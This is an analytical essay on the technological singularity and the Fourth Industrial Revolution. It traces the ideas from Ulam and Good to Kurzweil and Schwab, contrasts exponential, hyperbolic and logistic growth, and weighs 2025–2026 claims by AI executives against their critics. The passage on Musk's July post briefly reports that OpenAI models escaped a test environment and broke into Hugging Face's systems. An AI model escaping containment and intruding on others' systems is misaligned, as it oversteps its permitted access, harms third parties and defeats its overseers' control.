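# The technological singularity as a worldview in debates on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and its critics

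## Where the two ideas came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or control human affairs. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) drives this change, as machines match and then surpass human thinkers and take over the work of invention. The Fourth Industrial Revolution is Klaus Schwab's name for an industrial revolution that he claims is now merging digital, physical and biological technologies. Schwab founded the World Economic Forum, which brings political and business leaders together each January in Davos, Switzerland. The phrase became widely used mostly because of that meeting.

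Commentators often call the singularity the dominant worldview in discussions of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, though the history of the two ideas gives no obvious reason to expect this. The idea of the singularity developed among mathematicians and science-fiction writers, half a century before the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution came out of German industrial policy.

### The singularity, 1958 to 2024

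The technological sense of "singularity" goes back to a memorial article for John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and did early work on computers. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by going to infinity.

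The remark is one sentence in a long article, and Ulam does not make clear whether he or von Neumann used the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft hurriedly to meet a deadline. Vernor Vinge later credited the term to von Neumann, and Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage as von Neumann's own words. The common statement that von Neumann coined the term therefore goes beyond what Ulam wrote.

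Ulam's sentence also contains no mechanism. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked at Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, supplied one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Citing an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he valued the machine at a million times as much, but was uncertain whether that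 value would be positive or negative.

Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. Vinge, who gave the idea its name, was a science-fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists it as his first in print on the subject. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the world after that to the centre of a black hole, which no outsider can see into. Part of his evidence came from science fiction, where he wrote that anyone who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in the intervening years.

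Ten years later, he argued for the idea in full at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his predicted date mainly on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He read von Neumann as describing ordinary progress that was very fast, whereas he thought a singularity required superhuman minds. He thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not remain a human tool.

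Kurzweil, an American inventor of text- and speech-recognition systems, brought the idea to a much wider public. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described the singularity as a coming period of technical change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects it because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology as a whole improves exponentially. He put the singularity at about 2045, and he expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's, by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached 2045. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, and combined the hardware trend with a guess about how much machine computation it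 would take to disrupt society.

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, came out in June 2024 and kept the same date. He expects AI to pass the human level by the end of this decade and people to connect their brains directly to it by 2045. According to TIME, he cites ChatGPT and AI drug discovery as signs that human-level machines are close. He has not revised his forecast in nineteen years, which is a long time in technology forecasting, but this is little evidence of its accuracy yet because neither date has arrived.

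### How the Fourth Industrial Revolution got its name

The second idea began in 2011 at the Hannover Messe, a trade fair, where three men used a press conference to promote what they called "Industrie 4.0". They were Henning Kagermann, a physicist who had run the software company SAP; Wolfgang Wahlster, a professor of artificial intelligence; and Wolf-Dieter Lukas, a senior official in the German research ministry. The sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer later studied how their slogan spread, and most of what follows about it comes from her *The Vision of "Industrie 4.0" in the Making* (2017).

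The fourth industrial revolution is so numbered because it follows three earlier ones, based on mechanisation, electricity and information technology. It was to come from connecting everything in a factory to everything else. Each workpiece would carry a small transponder that reports its position and condition to the machines, so that a plant could make single items to order instead of long runs of identical goods. The German academy of science and engineering, acatech, whose president was Kagermann, wrote in its first strategy paper that such networks were "ushering in a fourth industrial revolution". The paper also promised help with resource efficiency, an ageing workforce and work-life balance, but Pfeiffer found little in it about how any of this would happen.

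She doubts that the idea began with the vision of three engineers. Drawing on more than 220 texts published between 2009 and 2015, she traces the narrative to the global economic crisis of 2009 and argues that it owed more to economic interests than to any new technology. Policymakers and researchers had long regarded manufacturing as "old economy", and the slogan brought it back to ministers' attention. Because she analyses discourse, her study can show who was talking and what they stood to gain, but not whether the technology was new.

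Schwab extended the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" beyond manufacturing in an article for *Foreign Affairs* in December 2015 and a book the next month. He also made "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution" the theme of Davos in 2016. Fortune's reporter (2016) thought the usual Davos themes were so vague as to be meaningless, but found this one an exception and recommended the book as a primer. In *The Intelligent Age*, Schwab (2024) says that he coined the term in 2016. He made it famous, but acatech had used it before him, and he had used it himself in the December 2015 article.

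The Forum has since moved on to a new term, the "Intelligent Age". In the same September 2024 article, Schwab announced that the world was entering this age, and he credited the change to AI, quantum computing and blockchain (a way of keeping shared digital records). The Forum made "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age" the theme of Davos in January 2025 and included the new term in its guide to the meeting's vocabulary, *Buzzwords and phrases you might hear at Davos 2025* (2025). According to Emirates7, Schwab told that meeting that the move from the industrial to the intelligent age was speeding up "at an exponential rate".

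The Intelligent Age has only partly replaced the Fourth Industrial Revolution in the World Economic Forum's language. A standard box in the 2024 article still includes the question of what the Forum is doing about the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the Forum still had a topic page under that name in May 2025. Schwab continued to write about the Intelligent Age in February 2026, according to Republic World's *Has intelligence replaced energy as primary source of power?* (2026). But neither phrase appears in the themes of the Forum's two large meetings that year. The Davos theme was "A Spirit of Dialogue", according to Xinhua's *World Economic Forum director calls for broad dialogue, cooperation*, and the theme of the June meeting in Dalian was "Innovating at Scale". WAM's *Summer Davos concludes in China with call to scale innovation* (2026) opens by presenting "exponential innovation"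 as a settled fact in the background to the Dalian meeting.

### Forecasts and scenarios

People whose job is to prepare for such changes practise technology foresight, the organised study of possible technical futures to guide present decisions. Governments, firms and research institutes all do it. Japan's government has surveyed experts about coming technologies since the early 1970s, and the oil company Shell has written scenarios for about as long. The World Economic Forum has its own foresight staff, one of whom co-wrote its September 2026 article *Powering growth in the new economy*, about a report on energy and competitiveness in 2035.

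The four possible futures in that report are scenarios. A scenario is a consistent account of one way things could go, without a claim that they will. Reports normally present several so that a minister or a board can check whether a plan would survive all of them. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or will happen with a stated probability, usually by a stated date. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is a forecast, and it has about four years left to run. Good also made a forecast when he judged it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

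Events can refute a forecast but not one scenario out of four. If none of the four happens, a reader can only complain that the set left out the future that did. A foresight report that treats the singularity as the direction in which things are going, rather than as one possibility among several, contains a forecast, and someone should be able to say what that forecast is based on.

Long-range technology forecasts usually extend a past trend. Pfeiffer objects that if the coming change really is revolutionary, past experience gives no sound basis for predicting its course. Her objection applies well beyond German factories. Kurzweil would reply that the growth curve keeps its shape through revolutions. Whether he is right depends on which kind of curve technological growth follows.

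### Three shapes of growth

Let x be whatever is growing, say the number of calculations a dollar buys, and let x' be the speed at which it grows.

Growth is exponential when the speed is proportional to what is already there:

x' = rx

The constant r is the growth rate, and the doubling time stays constant at about 0.69/r. Something that doubles every two years doubles ten times in 20 years, which multiplies it by 1,024. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it.

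Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate itself rises with x. Put ax in place of the constant r and the formula becomes:

x' = ax²

If x starts at 1 and a = 0.05, with time t in years, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t/20). It reaches 2 after 10 years, 4 after 15 and 8 after 17.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to 20 years, and at year 20 the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call this a singularity. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbola that fits the data well is also a sign that the process must change before the date when the curve reaches infinity.

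Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling K:

x' = rx(1 − x/K)

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when x reaches half of K, then slows as the curve levels off. Kurzweil's lily pads actually follow this curve, since they stop spreading at the edge of the lake.

All three curves in the table start at 1. The exponential and logistic curves both begin with a doubling time of two years, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

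| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| 15 | 181 | 4 | 153 |
| 17.5 | 431 | 8 | 301 |
| 20 | 1,024 | infinite | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | none | 970 |

At year 10 the exponential and the logistic curve differ by about 3 percent, and few measures of technical progress are precise enough to detect that. Even with a decade of excellent data, a forecaster at that point cannot tell whether the value at year 30 will be near 1,000 or near 33,000. The hyperbola is also misleading, because with these numbers it stays far below the exponential for almost the whole period and overtakes it only in the last week or so before year 20. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications, the exponential is a straight line, the hyperbola bends up and the logistic curve bends down. In practice, forecasters have to tell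 the curves apart by that bend or by knowing what drives the growth.

People in this debate say "exponential" for almost anything fast, and the formulas help to separate their claims. Kurzweil mostly means it literally. He says that growth rates at the singularity will still be finite but so steep that the curve looks vertical, which rules out a hyperbola. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", yet he also expected each generation of minds to create the next on a shorter time scale, which is faster than exponential. Even that does not guarantee a mathematical singularity. If every generation is twice as capable as the last and the waiting times are 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on, they add up to 20 years, and the curve reaches infinity at that point. If they shrink more slowly, as 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2 and so on, their sum grows without limit and the curve never reaches infinity. Growth is then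 roughly what Kurzweil calls "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Vinge also allowed for an S-curve. He wrote in 1993 that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off early in the twenty-first century, because engineers would fail to automate the design work needed to sustain the trend. The world would then have very powerful machines but no runaway progress.

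## Four meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" covers at least four claims, so a levelling-off in hardware would have ruled out the runaway that Vinge expected but not everything else that people call the singularity.

1. Acceleration: technical progress has sped up throughout history and is still speeding up.
2. A prediction horizon: there is a date beyond which people living before it cannot foresee even the outline of events. Vinge's reason was that minds greater than ours would be shaping them.
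3. An intelligence explosion: machines that design better machines start a chain of successors, and the chain runs far enough and fast enough to leave human intelligence well behind. This is Good's claim.
4. Divergence: some measured quantity follows a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does.

Acceleration is the easiest of these to agree with, and the vaguest. Someone who says that progress is accelerating may mean only that it is exponential, or that the growth rate itself is rising, which is a much stronger claim. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, also found writers measuring quantities as different as intelligence, computations per dollar, economic growth and the energy that flows through a given mass of matter. Others count milestones. The astronomer Carl Sagan, for example, laid out the history of the universe on a one-year calendar, where the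 steps in biological evolution come closer and closer together.

Every generation has some prediction horizon, and it usually recedes as people learn more. Vinge thought his would not recede, because no amount of study would let people follow the thinking of a greater mind.

Machines that improve themselves would not necessarily produce an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) describes a system in which each improvement is half the size of the one before. If the system starts at 1 and first gains a half, it reaches 1.5, then 1.75 and 1.875. It can keep improving forever without reaching 2.

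### Longer lists

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since around 2000, divided singularity thinkers into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. These correspond to the first three claims above. He also pointed out that the bold versions conflict. A forecaster who uses a smooth curve to predict when future inventions will arrive cannot also hold that the future is wholly unpredictable once superhuman minds exist. Anyone who cites Kurzweil and Vinge together as though they agreed overlooks this conflict.

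In 2010 Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine definitions of the singularity. Four match the claims above: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, the intelligence explosion and "infinite progress". Three more are self-improving technology, the emergence of superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task) and a transition to a new form of organisation. The eighth is a crisis caused by the world's growing interconnection. The ninth is the inflexion point of an S-curve, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow.

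Eden works at the Sapience Project, a London think tank that had studied the singularity since 2009. He could not judge the critics' objections because it was unclear what they were objecting to. Accounts of the singularity disagreed about its causes, consequences and date. Some authors expected it to take a few hours and others several decades. They also disagreed on whether it was an event or a period, whether it had happened before, and whether the new minds would be machines or enhanced humans. Eden thinks the last disagreement has done the most damage. People who expect superintelligent machines often fear them, while people who expect enhanced humans mostly look forward to an end to disease and ageing, and the press confuses the two.

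Eden concluded that all careful accounts share the elements of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The word "careful" makes this claim hard to refute, since an account that lacks one of the three can be dismissed as careless. One of his own examples also suggests that the three need not go together. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects something beyond human intelligence, but he sees no discontinuity. He argues that this step would matter no more in the history of the cosmos than earlier leaps in complexity. Eden classes him as a critic of the singularity, though he accepts two of the three elements.

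Eden also thinks the word came from black holes rather than mathematics. This fits Vinge's use of the word, since he made the comparison himself, but it is less convincing for Ulam, who was recalling a conversation between two mathematicians.

### Why one claim does not bring the others

Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time. Walsh raises this as the first of two "quibbles" about how people discuss the singularity. He contrasts the hyperbola 1/(1 − t), which has no finite value at t = 1, with the exponential 2ᵗ, which equals 2 at that point and stays finite afterwards. Walsh notes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, so the technological singularity they describe is not a mathematical one.

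Divergence need not involve intelligence. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports figures that Forbes compiled on how quickly the AI company Anthropic releases new models. It took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to reach the next leading model and 73 to reach the one after. Each gap is about 0.4 times the one before. If that had continued, the remaining gaps would have added up to about seven weeks, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models by the end of them, which would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Instead, the average gap across 2026 was roughly 60 days. The release dates didn't measure what the models could do, and Shivam notes that version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

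An intelligence explosion could follow a long slowdown in technical progress. Each invention might be harder to make than the last for two centuries, until a laboratory built a machine just good enough to start the chain Good described. The historical record would show no acceleration before then. Progress could also accelerate for centuries without machines designing anything, if growing numbers of well-trained people did all the inventing. Machines could also surpass human intelligence without an intelligence explosion. In 2016 Walsh expected them to do so in 30 or 40 years but thought a runaway improbable, because people might have to program much of that intelligence themselves.

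A prediction horizon also does not require superintelligence. Nobody in January 1914 could have described the Europe of 1919, though ordinary minds produced everything that happened in between. Some outcomes also remain easy to predict when superhuman ability is involved. A club player cannot foresee a strong chess program's moves, or they would play as well as the program, but they can be almost certain that it will win. This weakens Vinge's inference, because people who cannot follow a greater mind step by step may still be able to say something about where it will end up.

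### The scale on which intelligence grows

Walsh also quibbles that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a machine's intelligence doubles every year, going from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. A scale that counts the doublings instead gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is a straight line, even though the machine has done exactly the same things.

This hardly matters for transistors, which have a natural way of being counted, but intelligence has no natural unit. One of the most widely cited measures of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete at least half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Shivam, that figure rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. The 180-fold rise looks explosive on a chart in minutes, but on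 a chart in doublings it is a climb of about seven and a half steps. Task length is useful to know, but nobody has shown that a system that can do a twelve-hour task is 180 times as intelligent as one that can do a four-minute task, or that "180 times as intelligent" means anything.

The quibble weakens some of the four claims more than others. Taking logarithms turns the exponential into a straight line, but the hyperbola still reaches infinity at a finite time. On a scale that counts powers of ten, 1/(1 − t) is 1, 2 and 3 at t = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and it still reaches infinity at t = 1. Part of Good's claim also survives. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether a machine outdoes every person at every intellectual task, though it greatly affects how far behind people would be. Walsh does not press the point, but assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable scale exists and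 moves on to other objections.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney go further and doubt that there is a single scale. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI systems far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can manage. If they are right, "the point at which machines overtake us" is many points, some decades in the past and some perhaps a long way off.

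### Four announcements

The definitions matter because several heads of AI companies have recently announced that the singularity is near or has begun. The first was Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by declaring that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started".

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return, so the phrase suggests Vinge's prediction horizon, the point beyond which nobody can foresee events. The rest of the essay does not fit that meaning, because Altman forecasts life beyond that point. He predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find novel insights and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. He expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

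He did not claim an intelligence explosion either. He wrote that researchers were using AI tools to build better AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He added that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code with no human involved. Many readers missed this qualification. Fortune (2025) described his event horizon as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself", a stronger claim than his. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems, did not consider even the larval version new. He told a reporter for Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and that in computing it is as old as the compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code.

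Divergence does not fit either, because Altman describes progress as exponential and as "one smooth curve". That leaves acceleration, but an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so it has no point where a takeoff starts and no horizon to cross. Altman partly concedes this when he writes that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes the same observation in Live Science but draws the opposite conclusion, that the feeling of being at a turning point is no evidence of actually being at one, because every point on an exponential curve feels that way.

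Altman attaches dates to his forecasts, so they are easy to check. The one for 2026 has held up well. In July a mathematician announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades, found with the help of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But a reader can accept every forecast in the essay and still deny that we have passed an event horizon, because Altman never says what would be different if we had not.

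Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, used a more cautious image on 20 May 2026, when he said after Google's annual developer conference that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that he described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal, which makes the remark a forecast, most naturally of an intelligence explosion. Live Science took him to mean that the early stages had already begun. Both readings are fair, since foothills are arguably part of a mountain. He gave no date for the singularity and no way to recognise its arrival, so the remark could go unrefuted for decades.

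On 22 July Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity". He was replying to a post about recent advances in AI that mentioned an incident, disclosed days earlier, in which OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The context suggests machines getting beyond human control. Many definitions conflate control with prediction, but they are separate. A sheepdog can be predictably disobedient, and a lottery machine does what its operator wants while producing numbers that nobody can foresee. Musk did not say whether he meant a loss of control, a loss of predictability or something else. He had already made the same announcement in January, and nobody can check the claim because he gave neither a definition nor a start date.

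Three days later Altman told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) also quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". He said he had been waiting for it all his life and thought it would be hugely positive. He did not define the term in these remarks, and reporters supplied their own meanings. ABC News explained the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, which is close to Good's meaning. Live Science explained it as the threshold beyond which people cannot predict the technology's advance, which is Vinge's meaning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described him as announcing AI that surpasses humans, which matches neither Good's meaning nor Vinge's.

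Acceleration is again the reading that best fits Altman's earlier writing, since he thinks a gradual change is well under way. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains why this version is so hard to test. Kurzweil's singularity involves an unmistakable break, so he will be wrong if 2045 passes without one. In Altman's version, life still seems normal while the transformation proceeds, so each new capability can count as another sign that the singularity has arrived, and no observation seems to count against it.

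Musk went further on 22 November, after an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, is among the most famous open problems in mathematics. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," Musk wrote, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He named no model and offered no evidence. As Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* noted, the proof was still unverified.

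Opponents can at least dispute this claim, because superintelligence has a definition. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His reply is strong if driving counts among the intellectual tasks at which a superintelligence must excel, but weaker if driving is a physical skill. And even a correct proof would show only that a person and a machine together can do outstanding mathematics, not that the machine can excel at nearly every intellectual task.

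By then the word had acquired a looser business meaning. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, presents it as Silicon Valley's name for a turning point when AI drives change faster than people can keep up. This definition compares the speed of technological change with the speed at which people adapt, so people could fall behind even a steady rate of change if they adapted slowly enough.

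### The replies

The psychologist Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knows, none of these executives has defined the term, so he tries several definitions. If it means technology beyond human control, he says, people can still switch the systems off, and somebody at OpenAI launched the test that went wrong. If it means humans merging with AI through implants, as in one of Kurzweil's descriptions, that has plainly not happened. If it means that nobody can foresee the future any more, he does not think we are there, though he offers little argument beyond another person's post. He tests Good's meaning against ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. By his count, current AI can do no more than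 two.

The list is a fair test of Good's ultraintelligent machine, which must outdo people at everything, but a poorer test of whether an intelligence explosion has started. That explosion requires machines that are good at designing machines, and a system could excel at that and still write bad screenplays. Marcus does not deny that superintelligence will come one day, though he thinks it unlikely this decade. He doubts that later generations will identify a single moment as the singularity, and he finds Hassabis's metaphor of foothills "safer".

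Two computer scientists distinguished acceleration from an intelligence explosion. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville told Business Insider, as Shivam reports, that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Stuart Russell of Berkeley said that neither he nor Altman believed the threshold had been met. Russell pointed out that only a month earlier, Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If that still lies ahead, machines are not yet designing their own successors, which counts against the claim that an intelligence explosion has begun. It does not show that Altman was insincere, because someone who uses "singularity" to mean only acceleration can believe both that the threshold has been met and that AI will take on this research later.

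Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, was less dismissive. The Week quotes him comparing the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person crosses the event horizon and is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, yet notices no change around them. Vinge used the black hole to say that people outside cannot see in, while Bostrom uses it to make a point about irreversibility, since people inside may not know they have crossed. If he is right, the fact that daily life seems normal doesn't disprove Altman's claim that we have crossed, but Altman has no way of knowing that we have.

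Bostrom is more definite about the singularity in Good's sense. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but says they lack continual learning, meaning that they do not keep what they learn on the job. He compares them to a brilliant and highly educated recruit for whom it is always the first day at work. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) makes a similar point, that AI cannot yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter.

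Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in March that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, had in effect already arrived. Later, according to The Week, he dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious machines as speculative and "made up". The two statements are compatible, because a machine could match people at most tasks without being able to improve itself, and then AGI would not lead to an intelligence explosion. But in the brief remark that The Week reports, Huang gives no argument for why such an explosion should be fiction if AGI has already arrived.

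Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, although Shivam thinks it is the one meaning anyone can check because a system is either doing it or not. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its products. In one experiment, the company's agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap on an AI safety problem, where two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) asked two South African experts about Altman's claim, and they agreed on the test but disagreed about whether it had been met. Using self-improvement as a test would require fixing in advance how much of the research AI must do without human direction, and by when.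 Altman's remark about March 2028 comes closest to that, although a "significant fraction" could be almost any number.

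## What the Fourth Industrial Revolution claims, and whether it is one

The Fourth Industrial Revolution should be easier to test than the singularity, because its main advocate thinks it has already begun. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Schwab (2016) dates its start to the turn of this century, and the starts of the three earlier revolutions to about 1760, the late nineteenth century and the 1960s. He acknowledges that some academics see everything since 2000 as more of the computer revolution, but disagrees for three reasons, which he labels velocity, "breadth and depth" and systems impact.

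### Schwab's three claims

Schwab claims that the present revolution is moving at an exponential pace, whereas the earlier ones moved at a linear pace. He says this is because the world is far more connected than it was and because "new technology begets newer and ever more capable technology". Most of his evidence concerns how fast inventions spread. The spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, while the internet spread around the world in under a decade. By the end of 2015, eight years after the first iPhone, there were 2 billion smartphones.

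This evidence is weak. Schwab assigns the internet to the third revolution, so its rapid spread cannot show that a fourth one is faster. A few lines earlier, he reports that more than half the world's population still had no internet access. He also gives no figures to show that earlier growth was linear. In *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Ian Moll (2022) cites an estimate that British textile exports rose thirty-fold between the 1780s and about 1815, doubling roughly every six years on average. Two endpoints can't show whether that growth was linear or exponential, but it was fast for its time.

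The appendix to Schwab's book provides a better test, because the deadline for its forecasts has passed. In 2015 a World Economic Forum council asked more than 800 executives and technology experts whether 21 "tipping points" would occur by 2025. Seventy-nine percent expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads, but there were only a few thousand among well over 200 million vehicles. Eighty-two percent expected an implantable mobile phone to be on sale, and 76 percent expected a surgeon to have transplanted a 3D-printed liver, but neither happened. Respondents were most sceptical about an AI machine joining a company's board, which 45 percent expected, although the appendix notes that a Hong Kong investment fund had already appointed an algorithm to its board.

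None of the 21 items resembles ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022 and needed only a web browser. Software that runs on devices people already own can spread in months, while technologies that require new vehicles or new kinds of surgery may take decades. Describing the whole revolution as moving at a single exponential pace fits neither case well.

"Breadth and depth" refers to how many technologies are changing at once and how far they reach into people's lives. Schwab sorts them into physical (driverless vehicles, 3D printing, robots, new materials), digital and biological. He thinks their fusion makes this revolution "fundamentally different" from earlier ones. One of his examples is bioprinting, which would combine 3D printing with gene editing to produce living tissue for repairing the body. Another is gene sequencing, which depends on computing power. The Human Genome Project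 took more than ten years and cost $2.7 billion, but by 2016 a laboratory could sequence a genome in a few hours for under $1,000.

He uses "systems impact" to mean that whole countries, companies and industries are changing how they work. His most striking illustration compares the three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014. Their revenues were almost the same, at $250 billion and $247 billion, but the Californian companies were worth about 30 times as much on the stock market and employed 137,000 people instead of 1.2 million. The comparison makes Silicon Valley look slightly better than it should, because it ignores inflation, which nearly doubled prices between those years, and leaves out the workers at outside suppliers who assemble phones and computers. It does show that a very valuable company can now employ few people directly, but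 three companies can't show whether the rest of the economy has changed in the same way.

### What Schwab shares with Kurzweil

Schwab's sentence about technology begetting technology describes the same feedback as Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of tools helps to make the next. Both men think progress is exponential and complain that other people think linearly. Schwab worries that decision-makers are stuck in "traditional, linear (and non-disruptive) thinking".

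Kurzweil and Schwab also both expect separate fields to merge. Kurzweil's are genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and by robotics he chiefly means AI. These correspond fairly well to Schwab's biological, physical and digital technologies. Both expect the merger to change human beings as well as their tools. Schwab writes that biotechnology and AI are "redefining what it means to be human", and foresees a division between people who accept radical enhancement and those who go without it.

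Unlike the singularity, Schwab's revolution could run its whole course without a machine cleverer than a person, and in most cases he expects the new technologies to enhance human work and thought. In a box about ethics, he does raise the possibility of machines "out-thinking us", but his next sentence is about the algorithms that Amazon and Netflix use to recommend books and films. He also quotes a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that people may be unable to control AI in the long run, and the appendix lists "existential threat to humanity" among the drawbacks of AI in decision-making, alongside job losses and hacking. His argument does not depend on any of these passages.

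Schwab does not set a date for any break in history either. He comes closest in the appendix, where he remarks that processors would match the processing power of the human brain in 2025 if Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, kept its pace. Kurzweil builds a forecast on calculations of this kind, whereas Schwab moves straight on to the algorithm in Hong Kong. He writes that it would be naive to claim to know exactly where the revolution will lead, and he insists that people can still shape it. A reader can therefore accept everything in Schwab's book and still reject the singularity. But both rely on the exponential premise, so an objection to it counts against both.

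### Rifkin's objection

Jeremy Rifkin published an objection on 14 January 2016, the week before the Davos meeting on Schwab's theme. Rifkin had written about the digital economy since the 1990s, had advised the European Union and the Chinese government, and had published *The Third Industrial Revolution* in 2011. Moll (2023) quotes his central argument in *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'*. Rifkin argued that digital technology turns text, sound, pictures and even physical and biological systems into information, which engineers can then connect in networks. Blurring the lines between the physical, digital and biological is therefore inherent in digital technology, and had been happening for decades before Schwab announced it.

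Rifkin deals with velocity in the same way. He agrees that the cost of digital technology has been falling exponentially, but points out that this had been going on for more than 30 years. As with Altman's takeoff, the curve gives no reason to date the start to 2000 rather than 1985 or 2015. Schwab half concedes the point about fusion too, since he writes that all the new technologies depend on digital power. Rifkin had a stake in this, because a fourth revolution would have made his third one look out of date, but that doesn't affect whether he was right.

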